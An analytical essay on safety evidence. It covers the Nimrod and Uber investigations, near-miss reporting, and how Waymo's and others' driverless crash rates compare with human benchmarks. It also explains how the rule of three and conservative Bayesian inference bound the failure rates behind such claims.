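On 2 September 2006, fuel touched a hot pipe and caught fire inside an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, although the fleet's service history contained several warnings.

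For decades, the Nimrod's design had allowed fuel to reach pipes at about 400 degrees. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, describes how fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had come to seem normal. In 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227. The Haddon-Cave review said this should have been a "wake up call", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* criticises the failure to monitor trends in leaks or analyse past duct failures.

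In 1998 an RAF review team had also warned that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened the fleet's safety. Its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting about its report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". Ten years later, staff at the Nimrod's base raised many of the same concerns with Haddon-Cave. By contrast, AAPWG, a British working group on ageing aircraft, recommends using maintenance data, condition surveys and anecdotal information to estimate the probability of a hazard.

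The Nimrod safety case took four years and cost more than £400,000. The Ministry of Defence outsourced it to the manufacturer. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base took part, and very few knew it existed. Many of those who worked on it assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. According to the summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the project team rated the fire hazard from the hot duct as "Tolerable".

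The procedure above would have made that rating harder to defend. An analyst who treated a fuel leak near the duct as certain would have had to ask what else could prevent the loss of the aircraft. Very little could, because the crew could not reach that part of the fuselage and it had no fire suppression system. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving front-line maintainers and operators a major role in writing them.

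### The Uber test car

The Nimrod's safety case ignored the aircraft's history. Uber had no safety case for its test cars, and its managers had much less time to notice the warnings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the death of Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 and gave the probable cause as the test operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. Investigators looking only for someone to blame could have stopped there, and those looking only for a software fault could have stopped after finding that Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

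The NTSB also examined Uber's decisions. The company had removed the second person from its test cars a few months before the crash. It had no safety division or safety plan, and it had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The investigators concluded that poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency had contributed to the crash, and that all three stemmed from an inadequate safety culture.

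In December 2018 *The Information* reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck group, had emailed a warning to executives and lawyers five days before Herzberg's death. Miller wrote that the test cars were being damaged nearly every other day and that the company rarely dismissed operators for repeated poor driving. He also described a near miss in which a car had driven onto a pavement, and said colleagues had ignored it for days.

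Miller's email contained most of the information needed for triage, but Uber had no process that required anyone to act on it quickly. Five days may not have been enough to change much, although the company could have stopped testing within a day. If supervisors had watched a random sample of the operator recordings every week, as airlines analyse flight data, they would have had months to find out how often operators looked away from the road.

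### Objections

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so failures combine in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Scott Sagan tested this view and the Berkeley researchers' view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near misses with American nuclear weapons, and found that the evidence fitted Perrow's better. Fear of blame and the interests of each unit had often kept people from learning.

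A fleet of robots is more loosely coupled than a reactor, because one robot's collision doesn't normally cause another's. But a shared software update or remote support centre can make many vehicles fail together, as the San Francisco power cut showed. Perrow's argument is therefore a good reason to release updates in stages and to make sure vehicles can stop safely without remote help. Reporting may still be useful even if Perrow is right, because an organisation that can't prevent every accident may be able to prevent some.

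The objection that the evidence for these practices is mostly observational is harder to answer. Researchers chose to study aircraft carriers and air traffic control because their safety records were already good. Flying became safer after 1976, but aircraft also gained better engines, navigation and ground-proximity warnings. The Nimrod and Uber cases have the opposite bias, because investigators look for ignored warnings after a disaster but seldom look for them in companies that haven't had one. The NRC takes the fact that precursors have not trended upward over ten years as a sign that its oversight remains effective, but they might not have done so without that oversight either.

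Individual cases are better evidence of the value of near-miss reporting than comparisons between industries. For example, a report might lead a firm to find that two safeguards share a camera. Such findings justify the cost of a reporting system, but merely having one is not a reason to predict a lower injury rate in the safety case.

The number of reports is also ambiguous, because a rise may mean more danger or more willingness to report it. Amy Edmondson found in a 1996 study of hospital units that better-led nursing teams had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. A fleet operator can partly separate the two explanations with its automatic logs. Suppose staff report 20 hard stops in June and 40 in July, and the robots also log hard stops. If the logs show 100 hard stops in both months, staff reported 20% of them in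 June and 40% in July, so they have probably become more willing to report. If the logs show 100 in June and 200 in July, staff reported 20% in both months, and hard stops have doubled.

This check works only for events that the machines can log. Automatic logs capture thousands of events that no employee sees, but not those that the sensors miss. If low sun hides a van from a robot and nothing makes the robot stop, the van's driver may be the only person who knows there was a near miss.

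## Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Near-miss reports can show an operator what might go wrong with its machines, but not whether the machines injure people more often than human drivers do. To find that out, analysts compare the fleet's crash rate with a benchmark, usually the rate for human drivers in the same places. Dividing crashes by miles doesn't make the comparison fair by itself, because the result still depends on how analysts build the benchmark and on where and in what conditions the vehicles drive, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* points out.

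In January 2024, researchers from universities, insurers and driverless car companies met in Washington to discuss how to compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. Some of them then wrote *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024). RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, and "retrospective" means that the comparison uses crashes that have already happened. The paper makes 15 recommendations, five each on the quality of the data and methods, openness about sources and limitations, and how to state the results.

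The checklist requires researchers to deal with differences in how people and companies report crashes, use the same units for both rates, and account for the main sources of uncertainty. It only recommends allowing for differences in where and when the vehicles drive, perhaps because the data often don't exist, but doing so can change the result as much as any of the required items.

### Making the two rates comparable

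Human crash rates usually come from police reports, which omit most minor collisions, but driverless car companies had to report all of theirs to NHTSA until June 2025. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Including such collisions in a comparison with police-reported human crashes would make driverless cars look more dangerous than they are.

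One solution is to count only outcomes that both sources record in much the same way, such as crashes that set off an airbag. Scanlon and colleagues explain that towing isn't comparable, because a light knock can disable a driverless car's sensors and the company then has it towed, whereas a person would drive home after the same knock.

Waymo compares only crashes in which something touched its car, because police data don't list vehicles that nothing touched. This excludes crashes that a car causes without being hit, such as when a taxi brakes for no reason and cars behind it collide with each other. The exclusion applies equally to human drivers, but if automated cars cause more of these crashes than people do, the comparison won't show the difference.

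Crash rates vary by road, so a fair comparison has to account for where the fleet drives. Suppose people crash six times per million miles in a city's centre and twice in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8 crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre and crashes three times per million miles looks slightly worse. But people who split their driving the same way would crash 4.8 times per million miles, so the fleet's crash rate is about 38% lower than theirs. Waymo adjusts its benchmarks this way, weighting the human crash rate in each small area by the miles its own cars drive there. It also leaves freeways out of the human data.

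A driverless taxi's crash rate is comparable to the number of crashed vehicles per mile among human drivers, rather than the number of crashes per mile. In 2022, American police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles, and Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. This works out at 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless taxi that crashes once in 100 miles has therefore done as well as each of them.

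A company counts its own crashed vehicles and its own miles, so the right benchmark is the vehicle-level rate of 3.3 per million miles. A fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles has a rate about a quarter lower than that, but it would seem about a third worse if compared with the crash-level rate of 1.9. It is easy to use the crash-level rate by mistake because official summaries often give the number of crashes rather than the number of vehicles in them.

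Scanlon and colleagues also recommend stating crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles between crashes halves the crash rate, but going from 750,000 to a million cuts it by only a quarter, though both add 250,000 miles.

**Unreported crashes.** NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. To correct for this, analysts can divide the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes includes this correction and is 3.77 per million miles. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true figure may vary by city. Waymo doesn't correct its benchmarks for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those two comparisons probably understate its advantage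 slightly.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo's latest release, from September 2026, covers 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into 11 types.

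For each outcome, Waymo publishes the percentage reduction in crashes relative to the human benchmark and how many fewer crashes that represents, so the actual counts can be calculated. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction is 94.8%, or 55 crashes. Human drivers would therefore have had 55/0.948 ≈ 58 such crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had three.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
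|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution. A fleet that averages more or fewer than three crashes over this distance could still have exactly three by chance. The upper limit is 8.8, the average at which a fleet would have three or fewer crashes only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 0.6, the average at which it would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing these limits by the expected 58 crashes gives 15% and 1% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%.

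Waymo's cars therefore had far fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, but the 95% figure is imprecise. The company reported 92% at 170 million miles, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives 94% at 220 million. The rise from 92% to 95% is not evidence that the cars improved, because all three figures are well inside the interval.

A single city's figure can be much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about 15% of the time by chance.

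The interval accounts for random variation, but not for missing crashes or a benchmark that is too high. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three such cases turned out to be serious, the count would double and the reduction would fall to 90%.

News reports can also change what the numbers mean. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives 841 as the number of injuries Waymo says it avoided. The figure is the number of avoided crashes in which at least one person would have been hurt, so the number of people who avoided injury could be higher.

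### The insurance institute's count

The most useful outside check is an IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It covers every crash report that companies testing or operating highly automated vehicles filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They also excluded two that had no usable description, which left 736.

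The three researchers then read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known name on its side. At least two had to agree on each answer, and all three discussed the crashes where two did not agree. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups, 22% of the 736 crashes.

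Waymo's cars accounted for 89 of those 159 crashes, and 64 of the 89 happened with no driver in the car. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in this period, so their driverless crash rate was 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower.

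The study's data also show how much the definition of a crash matters:

| Waymo's driverless crashes | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that remained after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Rated "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Rated "yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The top row is unfair because it compares scrapes with police-reported crashes, but someone who divided the federal crash count by Waymo's mileage would get a similar figure. The choice between the other two rows is a matter of judgement, and the researchers chose the one less favourable to Waymo.

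Teoh and colleagues also checked their ratings against the crash reports, which note whether the police were involved. The police were involved in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest. They take this as a sign that their count is, if anything, too high. However, those percentages imply that the police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. The check shows that the ratings are sensible, but not that the count is too high. People may call the police more readily, though, when the other car has no driver.

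The results varied widely by city. The intervals below are exact Poisson intervals for Waymo's counts.

| City | Waymo crashes | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
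| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 4% higher | 87% lower to almost four times as high |

The Austin figure provides almost no evidence about safety because Waymo had only two crashes there. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's crash rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate instead of 4% higher.

### Why the San Francisco figures differ

In San Francisco, Waymo reports a crash rate 90% lower than that of human drivers, while IIHS reports one 35% lower. The figures differ partly because Waymo's covers crashes with injuries, while the IIHS figure covers all police-reportable crashes. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data show a 76% reduction, based on five crashes where human drivers would have had about 20.

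IIHS and Waymo also use different benchmarks for human drivers. IIHS used the crash rate for the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars drove almost entirely within San Francisco in those years. The IIHS benchmark is about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's is 6.7, about five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars drive most.

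Local reporting habits may matter too. In the IIHS data, 53% of the human crashes around San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. It is more likely that a smaller share of minor crashes in the Bay Area reaches the police database than that people there are so much worse at avoiding injury. If so, the researchers' "reasonable person" reports more crashes than real people there do, and the 35% figure understates Waymo's advantage.

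Waymo's benchmark seems to reflect the streets its cars use more closely, but the estimated safety benefit depends heavily on that benchmark. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles and about 59% of the 841 injury crashes it says its cars avoided. If the San Francisco benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 76% instead of 82%.

Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues adjusted for it in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, using traffic counts from the company Inrix. They found that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m. and that Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at risky hours and in risky places than people do. People who drove at the same times and places as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71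 times as often as the average driver. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer serious ones than that higher benchmark. All four researchers are named on Waymo's own site, so an outside group should repeat the work, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, led two studies with Waymo that compared liability claims for Waymo's cars with those for human drivers. In the first, over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. For the second, over 25 million miles, Waymo reports 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

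The second study also compared Waymo with human drivers in recent cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car. The reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo's injury claim rate was 8% of the rate for all drivers and 10% of the rate for drivers of recent cars, which implies that the rate for recent cars was about 20% lower than average. Comparing Waymo with newer cars makes the benchmark harder to beat but hardly changes the conclusion.

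A liability claim usually means that someone blames the insured driver, so claims measure something different from crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that in two-vehicle crashes, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times and Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice. Those 13 crashes would seldom lead to a successful claim against Waymo. This may be one reason the reduction in injury claims is larger than the reduction in injury crashes. Outsiders also can't recalculate the reduction in claims, because insurers don't publish their claims files.

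### Tesla and other operators

No other driverless operator publishes enough mileage data for this comparison. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, which stopped operating without drivers in October 2023, and ten for Zoox, but without enough mileage data these counts can't be converted into crash rates.

The crash reports allow a comparison of crash types. Among police-reportable driverless crashes, 29% of Cruise's and 17% of Waymo's were T-bone collisions, in which one vehicle hits another's side. This doesn't show that Cruise's cars had more T-bone collisions per mile, because a company can have a high share of one type by having few of the others.

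*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla gave investors these figures in July 2026. Even if "notable" meant any crash that set off an airbag, this would be weak evidence that the robotaxis crash less often than human drivers. Waymo's human benchmark for such crashes in Austin, where Tesla also operates, is 2.32 per million miles, or about 0.9 per 380,000 miles. A fleet that crashed at that rate would have about a 41% chance of having no such crashes over that distance.

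Tesla has far more miles with its driver-assistance system, but a person supervises the driving, so those miles can't show how the software would perform alone. The mix of roads also changes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, notes that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of the system's miles in about a year. If crashes were three times as frequent per mile in the city as on the highway (a made-up ratio), this shift alone would raise the overall crash rate by 7%, even if the cars drove no differently on either type of road. The newsletter also reports that crashes grew faster than miles, which is a reason to investigate, but an analyst would need separate crash rates for city and highway driving to show that the system had become less safe.

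### What critics say

*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. One concern is that Waymo compiles the mileage, writes the crash reports and employs the researchers. Waymo replies that anyone can check its calculations because it publishes its mileage by area and a list of crashes with their federal report numbers. The IIHS study addresses the concern better, because its researchers used a different method and still found a large reduction. However, they relied on the same mileage and on Waymo's descriptions of its crashes. Two of the three researchers also wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo staff, so the study is less independent than it could be.

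The IIHS result would reverse only if Waymo's cars had driven about a third of the miles the company reports, or if the company had hidden around 140 police-reportable crashes. Cruise did mislead NHTSA about one crash, but hiding 140 would be much harder because most crashes involve another driver who can complain. An independent audit of the mileage would still be worthwhile and would probably be cheap.

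It is hard to settle which human drivers should be the benchmark. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people in old cars with poor brakes. Waymo says the average is the right benchmark for its comparison, which measures how its cars affect road safety as it is now. It would also like to compare its cars with sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles sober people drive in each city. IIHS agrees that both comparisons are legitimate, but adds that a driverless car isn't "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers.

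The uncertainty can be bounded without the missing data. If sober, attentive people in new cars had only half as many serious crashes per mile as the average driver, they would have had 29 over the same distance, rather than 58. Waymo's three would still be a 90% reduction, with an interval of 70% to 98%. Careful drivers would have to be about 85% safer than average before the interval included no difference between them and Waymo. That seems unlikely, though perhaps not impossible for the very best drivers.

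The choice of human benchmark matters most when a safety case includes a claim about a particular kind of driver. For example, comparing a vehicle's crash rate with that of all drivers doesn't directly test whether it meets Britain's aim of matching careful and competent drivers. A company that relies on this comparison should say how much safer than average it assumes a careful and competent driver to be.

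Empty cars also complicate the comparison of injury rates, because a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a Waymo car with nobody inside. Of those, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board. Waymo points out that its injury count includes people outside its cars, and that its cars' airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Since Waymo's rate of airbag crashes is also 82% lower than that of human drivers, empty seats can't explain most of the difference in injury rates.

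Empty cars may explain some of the reduction in injury crashes. If the empty cars in the IIHS study had carried passengers, and injuries had been as common as in the occupied ones, there would have been about 39% more injury crashes and the reduction would have been 74% instead of 81%.

Empty driving also reduces the safety benefit per passenger trip. If a taxi drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, an 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile would be a 64% reduction per trip, compared with a person who drove straight there. Trips that people would otherwise have made by train, or not at all, add crashes. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. That threshold is too low where its cars replace human driving, since they could drive more than five times as far before causing as many injury crashes, and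 too high for new trips, which add crashes from the first mile.

The comparison also covers a limited kind of driving. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticized the cars for traveling only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's comparison is for surface streets because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. None of the cities has much snow. The RAVE checklist warns against applying results to conditions outside the study and, for the same reason, against using a fall in minor crashes to predict a fall in serious ones. Waymo follows this advice for deaths, which it doesn't report separately because its cars haven't driven enough miles to support a conclusion.

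Finally, a low overall crash rate can hide a higher rate for one type of crash. In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, but its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher. The cyclist result came from three crashes, so it could easily have been chance. Waymo's larger data set now shows nine injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65. More miles resolved the question because cyclist crashes had been recorded and counted separately.

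More miles help much less with a dangerous behaviour that hasn't caused a crash yet, such as illegally passing a stopped school bus, which Waymo's cars have done. Suppose a fleet did this once every million miles, and one pass in 2,000 seriously injured a child (both figures are made up). Over 271 million miles there would be 271 passes and an 87% chance that no child was seriously injured. Even if one was, serious crashes would rise from three to four, and the headline reduction would fall from 95% to 93%. The crash rate would give the company almost no reason to investigate, whereas a bus driver's complaint could reveal the problem after the first pass.

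## How much confidence operation without failure gives

Deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive for years without causing one. Its recorded death rate is then zero, which is almost certainly too low, so analysts calculate how high the true rate could be.

Suppose a machine fails at an average rate of r per mile and every mile is equally risky. The chance of n miles without a failure is exp(−rn), where exp is the exponential function. This chance drops to 5% when rn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

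r = 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system operates for n kilometres without injuring anyone, the 95% upper confidence bound on its injury rate is about 3/n per kilometre. A grocery firm's robots covered 20,000 km in trials without injuring anyone, so the bound on their injury rate is 3/20,000 per km, or about one injury per 6,700 km. The firm claims less than one injury per million kilometres. To support that claim by the rule of three alone, it would need 3 million km without an injury.

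The 95% means that a machine with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. A robot with faulty brakes could drive 3 million km without a failure by luck, and nobody who knew about the brakes would be 95% sure that it was safe.

### The mileage needed for a claim about deaths

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet that wanted to show it was at least as safe would need

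3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

Showing that self-driving cars are slightly safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate is 20% lower, RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles, Zhao and colleagues report. Over that distance, there would be about 43 deaths with self-driving cars and about 54 with human drivers. Over a shorter distance, a 20% difference could too easily be due to chance.

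The American road death rate has risen since 2013. NHTSA put it at 1.26 per 100 million miles in 2023 and estimated about 1.2 for 2024. At the 2024 rate, the requirement falls to 250 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026. If none of them had been in a fatal crash, the upper confidence bound on their death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, just under the human rate.

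At least two fatal crashes have involved Waymo's driverless cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo car, and another vehicle then hit and killed the rider. Waymo's cars were probably not to blame for either death. But the fatality rate for human drivers also includes crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong, so analysts comparing the two rates can't exclude such crashes only for Waymo.

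The 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7 after one event and 6.3 after two. Waymo's two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles therefore give an upper bound of 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human death rate. This comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo because it compares crashes with deaths. American fatal crashes involve about one and a half vehicles on average, so the matching human benchmark is nearer 1.7 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is still below Waymo's upper bound. With no further fatal crashes, the fleet would need about 370 million miles in total to bring the bound below the benchmark.

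Waymo therefore can't yet claim on this evidence that its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. The claim may well be true, since the fleet's recorded rate of 0.7 per 100 million miles is lower than the national benchmark. That benchmark also includes motorways and country roads, where Waymo's cars have driven little.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

RAND's method gives the same result for a car with a thorough safety case as for one with none. Bayesian methods can account for the difference. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate.

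Choosing the prior is difficult because a record without failures contains too little information to correct a bad choice. A uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 per mile as equally likely, gives the same requirement as RAND, 275 million miles. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice meant to be neutral, requires only about 176 million. An assessor could thus reduce the required distance by about 100 million miles by choosing a different prior, without knowing anything more about the car.

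In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only a confidence c that the failure rate is at most e, an ambitious engineering goal. The claim to be supported is that the rate is at most p, a less demanding bound than e. Many priors fit the assessor's statement, and CBI uses the one that gives the claim the least support.

For a record without failures, that prior is easy to find. The assessor has to place a probability of c somewhere at or below e. A clean record is least likely there if the rate is exactly e, so the most pessimistic choice is to put all of c at e. The remaining doubt, 1 − c, could lie anywhere above e. Any of it between e and p would help the claim, so a pessimist puts none there. Among rates above p, a clean record is most likely just above p, so all the doubt goes there. Bayes' rule then gives the lowest possible confidence in the claim after n miles:

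c·exp(−en) / [c·exp(−en) + (1 − c)·exp(−pn)].

Zhao and colleagues prove that no prior consistent with the assessor's statement gives a lower figure. In their example, the claim is that the car matches the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident in the claim, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. The formula above reproduces both numbers.

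A goal ten times better than human drivers is easier to defend. The formula is also simpler to use in terms of odds:

odds after n miles = odds before × exp[(p − e)n].

With this goal, the odds double with every 71 million miles driven without a death. To reach odds of 19 to 1, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence (9 to 1) needs just over one doubling, while an assessor who starts with 50% confidence (1 to 1) needs more than four.

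| Confidence beforehand that the car is ten times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 70% | 214 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

CBI requires fewer miles than RAND's method only if the assessor is at least 56% confident at the start. In the last row, the driving adds nothing because the assessor already believed the claim. CBI also can't support any claim stricter than e, however far the cars drive, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in a lower rate.

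### Conservative for one question only

A prior that is pessimistic for one question can be optimistic for another. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the fleet meets the goal of being ten times safer than human drivers, the fleet has driven 10 million miles without a death, and a regulator asks for the expected death rate. Reusing the prior from the formula above gives 2 deaths per billion miles. A prior that assigns the remaining 10% probability to a rate about ten times the human one gives 5 per billion. This second prior fits the assessor's statement equally well, so the first answer was too low by a factor of 2.5.

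Zhao and colleagues warn about this error. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) instead derives the worst-case chance that a system will get through a given amount of future use without failing. For the assessor with 90% confidence and 76 million miles without a death, the chance of another 76 million without one is at least about 90%. Operators may find this more useful than a bound on the rate, because it describes what is likely to happen to their own fleet.

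### Where the starting confidence comes from

Most of the argument over a CBI result will be about c. Zhao and colleagues would estimate it first from the track record of similar systems. If engineers had verified 50 comparable systems in the same way and long use had shown 45 of them to be free of dangerous faults, 90% would be a natural starting value for c. The assessor would then lower it to allow for doubts about the data. For driverless cars, there are not 50 comparable systems from which to make such an estimate.

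A second source of confidence is the car's design. Many driverless cars have a separate safety system that performs a simple action, such as stopping the car. If that system doesn't rely on machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods, and this can support confidence in the whole car. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, is less hopeful because such systems are far from perfect.

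Experts can also turn mixed evidence into a probability through a formal interview. Salako and Muhammad describe how an interviewer presents possible successes and failures and asks the experts how surprised they would be by each. American nuclear regulators formally interviewed experts for a large risk study when they lacked data on rare events. The procedure lets others inspect the judgement and reduces some biases, but the experts can still be wrong.

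Waymo's low rate of serious injuries is probably the best public evidence for a high c, because injuries are common enough to count. The evidence is indirect, though, since deaths may not fall in the same proportion as injuries. If an assessor bases c on the injury record of the first 150 million miles, only later miles should count toward n, so that the same miles aren't used twice.

### What one death costs

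The formula applies only to a record without failures. Once a failure has occurred, the assessor also has to state the lowest failure rate the car could have. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death per 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

The floor matters after a death because the most pessimistic prior then puts a car that meets its goal at the floor, where a death is almost impossible. Under that prior, the death is very strong evidence that the car does not meet its goal. With a clean record, the most pessimistic prior instead assumes that such a car only just meets its goal.

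In the example that needed 69 million miles without a death, a single death raises the requirement to about 1.6 billion miles, and each further death adds 1.5 billion. RAND's approach requires only 435 million miles after one death.

| Deaths | Rule of three, extended to deaths | CBI with 90% starting confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million miles | 69 million miles |
| 1 | 435 million miles | 1.6 billion miles |
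| 2 | 578 million miles | 3.0 billion miles |

The size of the penalty depends heavily on the floor. If the floor is one death per 10¹² miles, the requirement after one death falls from 1.6 billion to 0.9 billion miles. No fleet will drive far enough to tell these two floors apart. In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) calls CBI "brittle" because a single accident can make its results too pessimistic to use. That criticism seems fair for fatal crashes, since any large fleet will eventually have one. An assessor can reduce the problem by justifying a more realistic floor before the driving starts, but choosing one after a death would look like an excuse.

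### When failures come in clusters

All these calculations assume that the outcome of each mile is independent of the others. But failures can cluster. A storm may cause a car to fail repeatedly for an hour, or one error may corrupt the software's internal state and cause several more. Successes can cluster too, for example if a fleet happens to have a year of easy driving conditions.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extend conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to allow for dependence between outcomes. Their model has two unknowns, the overall chance of failure and the chance of failure immediately after another failure. Outcomes are independent if the two are equal and cluster if the second is higher. In the extreme case, a system either always fails or never does, so a long record without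 failure is hardly less likely than a short one and provides almost no evidence about the failure rate.

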